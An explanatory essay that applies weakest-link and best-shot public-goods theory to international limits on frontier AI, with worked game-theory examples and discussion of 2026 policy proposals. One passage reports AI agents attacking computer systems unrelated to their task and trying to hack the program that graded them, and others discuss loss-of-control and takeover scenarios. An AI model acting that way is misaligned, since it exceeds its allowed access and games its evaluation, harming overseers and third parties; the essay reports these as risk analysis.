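# The weakest-link structure of global AI safety and the single-defector problem

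## What are weakest-link and best-shot public goods?

The weakest-link problem in AI safety is the worry that a single country can undo the caution of all the others. If every country but one limits the most capable AI systems, and those systems are dangerous across borders, everyone's safety may depend on the country without a limit. Economists working on the theory of public goods studied this kind of problem decades before anyone applied that work to AI.

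The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the weakest-link case in 1983 with a story about a circular, flood-prone island called Anarchia. Each inhabitant owns a portion of the land and decides alone how high a dike to build on it. The sea comes in over the lowest dike and covers the whole island, so the height of that dike determines how well everyone is protected. *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012) retells the story with four landowners, where Andy's land floods if Carl builds a low dike, however high Andy has built his own.

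Flood protection on Anarchia is a public good because everyone benefits from it, whether or not they helped provide it, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Scott Barrett, an economist who wrote the opening chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), compares such goods to a meteor shower. One person's view takes nothing from anyone else's, and if a town dims its lights, every stargazer nearby sees better. Public goods invite free-riding, which means enjoying the good while leaving others to provide it. Within a country, the state can respond with taxes and conscription. No authority has those powers over states, so the supply of public goods between countries depends on what each government is willing to do.

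### Three rules and three games

Before Hirshleifer, economists usually assumed that the level of a public good was the sum of what people put in. He pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. Write xᵢ for the contribution of member i, and X for the level that everyone ends up with:

- **Summation good:** X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, the total of all contributions.
- **Weakest-link good:** X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the smallest contribution.
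- **Best-shot good:** X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the largest contribution.

Cuts in greenhouse gases are a summation good. The Richmond Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, gives asteroid defence as an example of a best-shot good, because one successful interception protects the whole planet.

States behave very differently depending on which rule applies, as an example with three imaginary states shows. Each state picks a level from 0 to 10 and pays 1 per unit. To predict their choices, economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

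Under the sum rule, suppose each unit of the total is worth 0.5 to every state. A state that gives a unit gives up 1 and gets 0.5 back, so it does best by giving nothing, whatever the others do, even though the unit is worth 1.5 to the three states together. If all gave 10, each would earn 15 − 10 = 5, but in equilibrium nobody gives and each earns 0. A promise to give 10 would not hold by itself, because a state that quietly stopped while the other two kept giving would earn 10 instead of 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if they all cooperated.

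Now suppose the lowest effort among the three states sets the level of protection for all of them, and each unit of that level is worth 2 to every state. When all three choose 10, each earns 20 − 10 = 10. If one state drops to 4, it saves 6 in costs but lowers everyone's protection, including its own, and earns 8 − 4 = 4. The other two, still paying for 10, each end up at −2. A state can no longer gain by free-riding, because the others' effort doesn't make up for its own cut.

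The same reasoning applies at every other common level. With all three states at 3, each earns 3. A state that goes up to 4 alone loses 1 because the minimum stays at 3, and a state that goes down to 2 alone earns only 2. So every common level from 0 to 10 is an equilibrium. All three states would prefer to be at 10, but no state can get them there alone.

If the only choices are 0 and 10, this becomes a stag hunt, in which a state does best to cooperate if the others cooperate and to defect if they do not. A state that goes to 10 earns 10 if both of the others do the same and loses 10 if either fails to. Staying at 0 guarantees it 0. It should therefore go to 10 only if it thinks the chance that both others will is above 50%. If it treats their choices as independent, and equally likely, it needs about 71% confidence in each. A government that strongly wants the good and means no harm could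 still stay at 0 because it doubts the others will contribute.

When the level of the good equals the largest contribution, and each unit is again worth 2 to each state, one state contributes 10 and earns a net 10, while the other two contribute nothing and earn 20 each. A second contribution would be wasted. There are three equilibria, one for each possible supplier, and every state prefers the two in which another state contributes. Only one state has to contribute, but the others free-ride completely, and the states may lose time waiting for each other.

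### When the players differ

Real states differ, and under the minimum rule their differences matter a great deal. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyzes such differences in computer systems whose reliability depends on the effort of several people. Agent i gets value vᵢ if the system works and bears a cost cᵢ per unit of effort. The probability that the system works, P(X), rises with X at a decreasing rate. Each agent therefore has a stopping point, the effort it would choose if it alone determined X. At that point, the expected value of one more unit of effort equals its cost, so vᵢP′(X) = cᵢ. Agents with a higher ratio of value to cost, vᵢ/cᵢ, have higher stopping points.

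Under the sum rule, the agent with the highest ratio does all the work and the rest free-ride. Under the minimum rule, no agent has a reason to do more than the one who does the least, so the agent with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone.

Suppose three states value a level X at 6√X, 4√X and 2√X, and effort costs 1 per unit, so they would stop at 9, 4 and 1. If contributions add up, the first state supplies 9 and the others nothing. If only the smallest contribution counts, the best equilibrium is 1, although a common level of 4 would maximize their combined net benefit. Moving from 1 to 4 would raise the first state's net benefit from 5 to 8 and the second's from 3 to 4, but would cut the third's from 1 to 0, so the third refuses. If the first state pays the third 2 on condition that it reaches 4, each of the three is better off by 1.

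Hirshleifer's own diagram, once corrected, contains the same gap. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1985) acknowledged drawing two players' preference curves with the wrong shape. In the corrected version, each player matches the other's contribution up to a personal limit. He still expected the players to settle at the highest level both would accept, but the efficient level lies above it, in a range where one player can gain only at the other's expense. Varian showed that the best equilibrium coincides with the social optimum only when the players are identical. Private information makes the problem worse. Barbieri and Malueg found in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* that even the best weakest-link equilibrium is inefficient when each player alone knows its own costs.

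Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, showed that several players may each be the sole supplier of a best-shot good in some equilibrium. Varian's conclusion that the agent with the highest benefit-cost ratio supplies everything therefore does not always hold. In the example with stopping points of 9, 4 and 1, the second state could end up as the sole supplier. Once it supplies 4, the first state earns 12 by free-riding and only 9 by supplying its own preferred amount.

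Cornes and Hartley also found that a gift of income can determine which player supplies the good. Suppose two players each have an income of 8, and each player's welfare is its private consumption multiplied by the level of the good. The supplier contributes 4 and has a welfare of 16, while the free-rider has 32. But if the player who expects to be the supplier gives 4 of its income to the other beforehand, the richer player becomes the only possible supplier and contributes 6. Both players gain, with welfare rising to 24 for the donor and 36 for the recipient.

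Aid for a weakest-link good should therefore go to the state that contributes least, because spending on a state already above the minimum does not increase the good. Aid for a best-shot good should go to whoever is best placed to make the largest contribution.

Liability rules also need to be different. Varian showed that under the sum rule, it is enough to charge the agent who can prevent failure at the lowest cost for the losses that failure causes the others. With a weakest link, everyone has to make the effort, and strict liability, under which a party pays for a failure however careful it was, does not in general ensure that they do. Varian's remedy is a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and a party pays only if it fell short. The standard also gives everyone the same equilibrium to aim for, out of the many in a weakest-link game.

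In Varian's model, adding agents with randomly drawn costs tends to lower the group's lowest cost and raise its highest. Reliability therefore rises under the sum rule and falls under the minimum rule. The fall comes from the variation in the newcomers' costs, since adding agents identical to the existing ones leaves the best weakest-link equilibrium unchanged.

### Between the minimum and the maximum

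Few real problems follow an exact minimum or maximum. In a "weaker-link" good, contributions above the lowest still help, but they help less the further above it they go. Burnett (2006) used this structure in *Introductions of Invasive Species* to model the exclusion of foreign pests. In *Transnational public goods*, Arce and Sandler (2001) considered weaker-link goods and their "better-shot" counterparts common in dealings between countries. Their examples include dike building, so even Hirshleifer's own illustration may not be a pure case.

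Cornes and Hartley put the whole range into one formula, which economists call the CES form (for constant elasticity of substitution):

X = (β₁x₁^ρ + β₂x₂^ρ + … + βₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The β's are weights, and ρ determines how well one member's effort can substitute for another's. Suppose three states contribute 4, 10 and 10, with weights of one third each. At ρ = 1 the formula gives 8, the average, which is the sum rule on a smaller scale. At ρ = −1 it gives 6.7, at ρ = −10 it gives 4.5, and as ρ falls toward negative infinity the result approaches 4, the minimum. At ρ = 10 it gives 9.6, and as ρ rises toward infinity the result approaches 10, the maximum. At ρ = −1, an extra unit from the state contributing 4 raises the common level by about 0.83, while an extra unit from a state contributing 10 still raises it by about 0.14.

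In one respect, this makes the problem harder. Cornes and Hartley proved that for ρ below 1, under ordinary assumptions about preferences, the game has a single equilibrium. As ρ falls and the rule comes to resemble a pure minimum, this equilibrium does not approach the best of the many that the pure minimum allows. Suppose there are three identical players, and each one's welfare is its private consumption times the public good. In the best weakest-link equilibrium, each gives half its income. Under the near-minimum rule, each gives a quarter, and that share shrinks towards zero as more players join.

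The reason is that under an exact minimum, a state that cuts its effort by one unit from equal levels loses a whole unit of the good. Under a smooth rule, however close to the minimum, a small cut from equal levels loses it only a third as much, because the other two states' efforts partly cover the gap. In the earlier example, where a unit of the good was worth 2, the state saves 1 for every 0.67 it gives up. The others then have reason to cut too, and the level falls to zero. The states would keep up their effort only if a unit were worth more than 3 to each. So the reassuring half of the stag hunt, in which no state wants to be the first to cut, can disappear when a holdout gets even partial protection from the others' work.

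Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods makes a similar distinction for disease eradication. Eradication is a coordination game if a country gains by eliminating the disease once all the others have done so. It is a prisoner's dilemma if the country would still not eliminate the disease at that point, even though all countries would be better off with it gone.

### What people did in the laboratory

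Glenn Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) described a laboratory test of Hirshleifer's theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. People played under all three rules, either in sequence, with the second player seeing the first player's choice, or by sealed bid. The theory implied that free-riding should be rarest with a weakest link and most common with a best shot. The results strongly confirmed this in sequential play. With sealed bids, players achieved only part of what the theory considered possible.

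Moving in sequence removes the doubt that spoils a stag hunt. In a weakest-link game, the first player knows that the second will match any contribution up to the second's own limit, so the first can safely contribute that much. Varian showed that only the best equilibrium then remains.

In a best-shot game, the player who moves first can leave the other to pay. The book *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* gives the payoffs that Harrison and Hirshleifer used. Two players could contribute $0, $1.64, $3.28, $4.10 or $6.50, and the larger contribution set the benefit to both: $1.95 for $1.64, $3.70 for $3.28, and so on up to $6.60 for $6.50. A player acting alone does best by contributing $3.28, for a profit of 42 cents. If the first player gives nothing, the second should therefore contribute $3.28, and the first receives $3.70 without paying. First players in the experiment roughly followed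 this strategy.

Prasnikar and Roth repeated the game in 1992 with players who kept the same role throughout. When everyone knew that both sides faced the same payoffs, first players contributed nothing in the last eight of ten rounds. When players knew only their own payoffs, one of the two still usually paid the full $3.28, but in more than half of those matches it was the first player, because free-riding on a best-shot good takes some knowledge of the other side's payoffs.

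A later comparison suggests that the best-shot rule itself makes people more willing to exploit each other. In *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002) ran three two-player games in which selfish play would always leave one player paying for everything. Over the last five of 14 rounds, this happened in 61% of the best-shot games, 17% of the summation games played in sequence and 1% of those played simultaneously. Players in the summation games mostly shared the cost. In a best-shot game, sharing is wasteful because a second contribution adds nothing, which may be why so many players accepted an unequal result.

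The evidence on weakest links is gloomier than Hirshleifer expected. In *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games*, Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis (2025) gave each member of a five-person group 60 tokens. Members earned what they kept plus twice the smallest contribution, which is the payoff from the three-state example plus a fixed sum. They chose simultaneously and joined a new group for each of ten games. Contributions averaged 34.8 tokens in the first game and then fell towards zero, although everyone contributing 60 was an equilibrium that would have doubled their earnings.

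Baranski and colleagues also found that bargaining could prevent the decline in contributions. In another version of the experiment, members saw what each had put in, then bargained over the proceeds and settled the split by majority vote. People who had contributed more tended to receive more, and contributions stayed high. When the experimenters hid individual contributions, the decline returned despite the bargaining. Contributions stayed high only when members could both see who had put in less and give them a smaller share.

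### Barrett's five kinds of global public good

Hirshleifer's three rules describe how contributions combine. In international politics, the kind of act a contribution is also matters, and Barrett's later book, *Why Cooperate?*, extended the list to five kinds. The table below draws on the version reproduced in Grace (2016), *Friendly AI as a global public good*.

| Kind | Supply depends on | Example | Is enforcement hard? |
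|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one state or coalition | Asteroid defence | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The weakest individual effort | Securing nuclear materials | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all states | Limiting climate change | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | States not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons | Yes |
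| Coordination | States doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | No, once enough states take part |

The first three correspond to the maximum, the minimum and the sum. Coordination goods are easy to provide because a state that departs from the common standard mostly inconveniences itself. Mutual restraint is harder because each state must refrain from something that would benefit it individually. Barrett treats it as requiring no financing or cost sharing, only agreement on what states must not do and some way of ensuring that they comply.

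The term "mutual restraint", however, does not specify how the restraint of different states combines. If each breach adds a little harm, as each extra tonne of a pollutant does, the sum rule applies and a single violator does little damage. If one breach is enough to endanger everyone, the minimum rule applies. Barrett's 2006 chapter puts defence against bioterrorism in this second class because a pathogen released in any one country leaves all the others vulnerable.

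## Is restraint in frontier AI a weakest-link problem?

A frontier AI limit is a rule that caps or slows the development of the most capable AI systems. It is a form of mutual restraint. Whether one breach would endanger everyone or only add a little harm depends on the kind of danger AI poses. The question is still partly hypothetical because no binding international cap on AI capabilities is in force as of the start of December 2026.

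### The limits of late 2026

The United States relies on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence), which President Donald Trump and executives from six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have a separate internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. A company can do all of this and still build as capable a model as it likes. The accord adds no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns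 day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

After a summit in Washington in September, the US and China announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, quoted the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, as confirming "no specific new AI developments" from the meeting. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on one point, that humans should always take part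 in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Even if both countries keep to that agreement, their developers remain free to build systems of any capability.

Some AI companies want stronger limits. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities in three steps:

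1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can and with attention to the difficulty of verifying compliance.

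Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Amodei also announced some unilateral restraint, which *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) described. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though no government has to follow any of these proposals.

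### From capability to restraint

Suppose that the danger to everyone depends only on the most capable AI system anywhere in the world. Write cᵢ for the capability of the best system in state i, and K for the highest capability that anyone could reach in the period. A state's restraint is how far it stays below that ceiling:

rᵢ = K − cᵢ

The state with the highest capability is then also the state with the lowest restraint, so

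min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ) = K − max(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Suppose the capability ceiling K is 100, and states A, B and C have systems at 90, 60 and 40. Each state's restraint is K minus the level of its system, which gives 10, 40 and 60. The world's protection depends on the smallest of these, 10. If B and C gave up AI altogether, it would still be 10, but if A alone came down to 70, it would rise to 30. A harm that depends on the highest capability is therefore equivalent to a good that depends on the lowest restraint. The choice of K doesn't matter, because raising it adds the same amount to every state's restraint.

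Under the formula, the weak link in frontier AI is also the most capable state, because it counts as the least restrained. C could break every rule in a treaty and change nothing until its system passed 90. This is an unusual kind of weak link. In disease control, the weak link may be a country too poor to run a good vaccination programme, and richer countries can help it.

For the same reason, a leader can make the world safer for a while by holding back alone. Suppose that the danger begins at 95 and that both A and B gain 5 points a month. Without any limit, A reaches 95 in one month. If A stops at 90, the danger begins when B reaches 95, which takes seven months. A's restraint therefore delays the danger by six months, the length of its lead over B, and any further delay requires B's cooperation. Amodei relied on a similar calculation in his September essay. He argued that even an extra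 year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. On his account, the United States could take part in a coordinated slowdown without losing its lead.

### When the low dike pays

Hirshleifer's islanders gain nothing from owning the lowest dike, but a state that shows less restraint in AI ends up with a more capable system, which may bring it revenue, scientific results and military power.

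AI developers describe the incentive this way. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called the argument that China will jump ahead if the US slows itself down "absolutely correct." OpenAI wrote that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. In the earlier three-state example, where a unit of protection was worth 2 and took 1 to provide, a state would gain by cutting its restraint if each unit it gave up brought AI benefits worth more than 1, and the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma.

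Restraint in frontier AI may therefore be fragile, like a weakest-link good, and also tempting to defect from, like cuts to greenhouse gas emissions. If so, a single state could have both the motive and the means to undo everyone else's caution.

### Two attempts to classify AI safety

In the 2016 post on friendly AI that reproduced Barrett's table, the research group AI Impacts (2016) considers a future in which governments lead the development of superintelligence, and divides the problem in two. A government that controls a superintelligence might keep the benefits for its own country or political allies. Preventing this requires every such government to hold back, so AI Impacts classes it as mutual restraint. Fear that a rival will seize this advantage could also start a race in which governments put speed before safety. AI Impacts classes the technical work of giving a system the right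 goals and keeping it under control as "single best effort", along with asteroid defence. It argues that some government would probably make a serious attempt at this work in its own interest, as long as there was no race.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and several Chinese institutions, sorted the problem differently. It treated common standards for assessing safety as an aggregate effort, which needs broad participation because developers might otherwise move to places with lighter rules. It applied the weakest-link model to basic safety capabilities and monitoring, and called for both in every jurisdiction that develops or deploys AI, since unsafe development in any one of them could put all the others at risk. It classed breakthroughs in fields such as formal verification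 (the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification) as "single best-shot".

Both works treat technical research as something one good effort can supply, but they differ on dangerous development. AI Impacts sees the difficulty as getting governments to refrain from something they want, so its remedies are treaties, norms and customary law. Its model is the taboo on nuclear weapons, which no state has used since 1945, even in wars against opponents that had none. Blomquist and colleagues describe the weakest link as a place that lacks basic safeguards, which suggests training, equipment and shared monitoring as remedies. These would help a government that wants to supervise AI but lacks the means, though they would do little about one that has the means and prefers to go ahead.

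Neither classification quite fits a cap on capabilities. The 2016 post has no weakest-link component, and the 2025 list has no category for mutual restraint. Elsewhere in the 2025 paper, Blomquist and colleagues do describe a prisoner's dilemma in which states hesitate to pay for safety while their competitors might be investing in offensive AI or economic advantage. A cap requires states to refrain from something, as AI Impacts emphasized, and if the danger comes from the most capable system, the state that refrains least determines the result.

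Blomquist and colleagues' emphasis on safeguards does correct the simple formula in one respect. A very capable system with excellent safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one with poor safeguards. Suppose A's system has a capability of 90 and safeguards that can handle anything up to 85, while B's has a capability of 60 and safeguards that can handle anything up to 30. A has 5 points of uncovered capability and B has 30. If that gap is what matters, B is the weak link, even though A's system is far more capable.

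### If anyone builds it

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the most uncompromising case that one defector is enough. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. By superintelligence they mean AI that far exceeds humans at almost every mental task. In their view, developers cannot choose an AI system's goals precisely, because they train the system rather than design it piece by piece. A system with the wrong goals and far greater abilities than ours would use the world's resources for its own ends, and people could not stop it. The outcome would be the same whether a democracy, a dictatorship or a well-meaning company had built it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a worldwide halt.

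A simple calculation shows how much of the weakest-link structure comes from this pessimism. If each state that builds a superintelligence independently has a probability p of causing a global catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe with n builders is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of catastrophe per builder | With one builder | With five builders |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% |
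| 1% | 1% | 4.9% |

If a single superintelligence has a 95% chance of causing catastrophe, persuading four of five states to stop achieves almost nothing. At 10%, persuading four to stop removes about three quarters of the danger, and at 1% the risks add up, much as emissions do. So people who disagree about how dangerous a single superintelligence would be also disagree, often without noticing, about whether partial restraint is worth anything.

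The assumption of independence, however, overstates the benefit of partial restraint. If all five builders use the same methods, they may share the same hidden flaw. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that the methods are fatal whoever uses them and a 90% chance that they are harmless. The danger is then 10% whether one builder proceeds or all five do. The minimum rule applies again, this time without requiring great pessimism. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about this kind of flaw, which comes from the methods rather than from a particular laboratory's carelessness.

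Even if superintelligence would be as hostile as they expect, a lone defector is fatal only if it can build one. A permissive state without enough specialized chips or engineers is not yet a threat. In comparing two scenarios for the US and China in 2028, Anthropic wrote that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute, the processing power it calls the most important ingredient of frontier models. But such a lead may protect against a defector only temporarily. If a dangerous system takes 100 units of compute today and better methods halve that requirement every year, a state with 10 units will be able to build one in a little over three years.

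A state can also steal a model it can't build. According to Landymore, Amodei said that one of the main reasons for delaying the next model's training was to better secure its weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. The possibility of theft makes laggards more dangerous than their own resources suggest. It also strengthens the case for restraint by the leaders, because laggards can't steal a model that hasn't been built.

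Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion also requires that the other states have too little time to respond. Recent events offer some support for this. Amodei wrote that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. In the same essay, he described an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

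The incident gave a warning while the damage was still small, which is some evidence against the idea that the first visible failure will also be the last. But six to twelve months is very little time for diplomacy. According to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* ("Five-year cycle of AI safety talks brought no progress", 2026), the AI100 project believes that rules to deal with AI's risks are possible only if the US and China cooperate. A defector that kept its work secret would leave the others even less time than Amodei's estimate implies.

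Finally, restraint is a weakest-link problem only if the other states have no adequate defence. Amodei disputes that condition, and expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. On Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, defenders could hold off a superintelligence only with a system about as capable, which would be just as likely to turn on them. This reply depends on their premise that nobody can yet make such a system safe. If one careful developer could, its system might protect everyone and so offset a single bad contribution.

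Suppose someone grants that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be hostile, then gives an 80% chance to each of the other three conditions in turn: that the defector can build it, that the others run out of time, and that their defences fail. The combined probability is about 51%. The book's title suggests much more confidence. Yet a government that put the figure at only about 5% would still have good reason to care what the least restrained state was doing.

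### What one good effort can do

The best argument that the problem is softer comes from safety research. Once someone invents a method for detecting deception in an AI system, any number of developers can use it. Blomquist and colleagues note that a great power with enough resources and enough at stake might pay for safety whatever the others contribute. Economists call such a state, or a group of them, a privileged group. On this view, the world does not need its least responsible government to cooperate as long as its most capable researchers succeed.

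Amodei built Anthropic's strategy partly on this idea, under the name "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Job candidates also tell rival companies which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and the rivals then take more interest in those practices. Amodei considers these effects very strong but accepts that commercial competition works against them.

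A published method protects people only from the systems whose developers apply it, however. Let kᵢ be the quality of the safety knowledge that state i produces and shares, and aᵢ how thoroughly it applies the best knowledge available. If each system is only as safe as the weaker of the two, the least safe system in the world is at

min(max(k₁, …, kₙ), a₁, …, aₙ)

Safety research is a best-shot good, but its application is a weakest-link good. If the best available knowledge is at 90 and three states apply it at levels of 80, 70 and 10, the resulting level of safety is 10. It would still be 10 if a breakthrough raised knowledge to 100.

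How serious this is depends largely on how the method affects the product. Developers will readily adopt a technique that makes their products more reliable, so even a government with no interest in safety may end up with safer systems. But if the technique makes a model slower or less capable, a defector has a strong reason to leave it out. Blomquist and colleagues describe a further complication, which they call the "safety-capability paradox". Better tools for interpreting what happens inside a model may help people supervise it, but may also help them build a more powerful one. Rival states may therefore be least willing to share the safety advances that developers would be happy to adopt.

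Defensive AI has a similar structure. One laboratory can find a flaw in widely used software and write a repair for everyone, but the repair protects only those who install it. A cap on capability can also weaken defence. If a treaty holds its members to a capability of 50 and an outsider reaches 80, the members must defend themselves with weaker tools than the attacker has. Without the treaty they might match the outsider, but they would also build more systems that could go wrong. Amodei's middle position, which favours a slower pace but rejects a pause, makes most sense for someone who believes that careful developers can stay ahead and keep their own systems safe. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a developer who stays ahead will only be the first to build an AI that kills everyone.

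Another reason for optimism is that most states couldn't reach the frontier. If only a few are close, an agreement among them could hold the frontier back for years, and permissive rules elsewhere would matter little during that time. AI100's emphasis on the US and China is consistent with this. The argument is sound for small holdouts but less reassuring about the leaders, because in late 2026 the US hosts most of the companies in the White House accord and has a president who opposes new rules.

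Critics also doubt that a small club would be enough. Responding to Amodei's proposal for coordination among democracies, the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argued that governance of risks on this scale cannot be limited to one coalition. The institute wants the UN General Assembly to start a process on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability, and it wants the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks to have a central role in setting testing and reporting standards. This is a sensible objection to a club of democracies, which would leave out China, but a weaker one to an agreement that included every state near the frontier, at least until others caught up.

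### Different risks, different rules

Much of the disagreement about single defectors comes from treating "AI risk" as one thing, when the harms that a limit on frontier AI might prevent combine in different ways.

| Risk | Whose restraint counts | What one permissive country can do |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over a system that can spread | The least restrained state's, if one such system is enough | Endanger everyone |
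| Misuse for cyber or biological attacks | Mostly the least restrained state's, though targets can defend themselves | Arm attackers in other countries |
| Accident contained in one country | Each country's own | Harm mainly its own people |
| Race pressure | That of the leading rivals | Little, unless it is close to the lead |

Loss of control most closely resembles Hirshleifer's flood, provided that the AI system can copy itself or act across borders and that others can't contain it. If they can sometimes contain it, each additional uncontrolled system adds to the danger, so partial restraint has some value.

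To misuse AI, an attacker needs only one model that is capable enough and poorly guarded. If a single country lets its developers release such a model for anyone to download, criminals anywhere can use it, even in countries that ban it. This resembles Barrett's example of bioterrorism. But an attacker with the model must still find a vulnerable target or obtain dangerous materials, and every country can make that harder on its own territory. Misuse is therefore closer to a weaker-link problem than to a strict weakest-link problem. The number of attacks also matters, so a second permissive country could increase the harm even if its models were no better than those of the first.

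Many accidents will stay inside one country. If a government lets an unreliable AI system run its electricity grid and the system fails, its own citizens lose power, and restraint by other countries could not have prevented it. Such a government has a direct reason to be careful. Blomquist and colleagues point out that many safety problems appear locally first, and they expect national and regional rules to become the building blocks of international ones. They give the example of the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, which led to better safety rules within the US before it contributed to international standards.

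Race pressure is almost the reverse of a weakest-link problem. A developer cuts corners because a rival is close behind, so the gap between the leaders matters more than the behaviour of the least restrained state. When one leader slows down, the other has less need to hurry, and both may become safer even before they sign an agreement. A country far behind the frontier puts little pressure on either of them. An agreement between the US and China could therefore relieve most of the race pressure between states even if dozens of other countries stayed outside it, though any one of those countries might still release a model that helps someone make a weapon.

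## Why would a state break a limit that protects it too?

A state that breaks a frontier AI limit endangers itself along with everyone else. It may still benefit if what it gains by defecting outweighs the danger it adds to the existing risk. That added danger shrinks as more states defect, so a state that would never be the first to break a limit may be willing to break it after several others have.

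### A limit with a tipping point

Suppose ten identical states have agreed to a limit. Each would lose 100 in a disaster, and each defector adds an independent 10% chance of one. A defector also gains 5 from its more capable AI and keeps it even if disaster follows.

A lone defector raises the chance of disaster from zero to 10%, so it expects to lose 10 to gain 5. It does better by keeping the limit, even if it cares nothing about the other nine states.

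Now suppose k other states have already defected. The chance that none of them causes a disaster is 0.9^k. Another defection matters only in that case, since otherwise the disaster happens anyway. Defecting therefore adds only 10 × 0.9^k to a state's expected loss.

| Other states defecting (k) | Expected loss added by joining them | Gain from joining them | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 5 | Keep the limit |
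| 3 | 7.3 | 5 | Keep the limit |
| 6 | 5.3 | 5 | Keep the limit |
| 7 | 4.8 | 5 | Defect |
| 9 | 3.9 | 5 | Defect |

This is a stag hunt with two equilibria. If all ten states keep the limit, each earns 0. If all ten defect, the chance of disaster is 65% and each state expects to lose about 60, net of the 5 it earns by defecting. Yet a state that returned to the limit alone would give up that 5 and reduce its expected loss from disaster by only 3.9.

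The tipping point is seven defectors out of ten states. With six, each defector would rather return to the limit. With eight, the remaining two states would rather defect too. At seven, each defector would rather return and each of the other three would rather defect, so the outcome depends on who moves first.

Governments may have to choose without knowing what the others are doing. If a state assumes that the other nine are equally likely to defect and choose independently, it will defect only when it puts each one's likelihood of defecting above about 74%. By this measure the limit is fairly sturdy, since a state needs to be only about 26% confident that each of the others will comply, compared with 71% in the earlier weakest-link example.

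Different gains from defecting produce different games:

| Gain from defecting | Game | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.9 | Harmony | Each state keeps the limit, whatever the others do |
| 3.9 to 10 | Stag hunt | Each state does what it expects enough of the others to do |
| 10 to 65 | Prisoner's dilemma | Every state defects, and all are worse off |
| Above 65 | Deadlock | Every state defects, and all expect to be better off |

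The size of the loss from a disaster matters in a similar way. With the gain held at 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if each state loses a little less than 50 in a disaster, and harmony if each loses more than about 129.

Raising the risk from each defector can deter states from defecting first, but it can also reduce the number of defections needed before the rest follow. At 4%, a lone defector expects to lose only 4, so every state defects. At 50%, a lone defector expects to lose 50, which is a strong reason not to go first. But once four others have defected, disaster is already 94% likely and a fifth defection adds only 3.1 to the expected loss, so the tipping point falls from seven to four. At 95%, one defection is enough to make every other state defect. The same is true at 10% if all the defectors' systems share one hidden flaw, because only the first defection then adds any danger.

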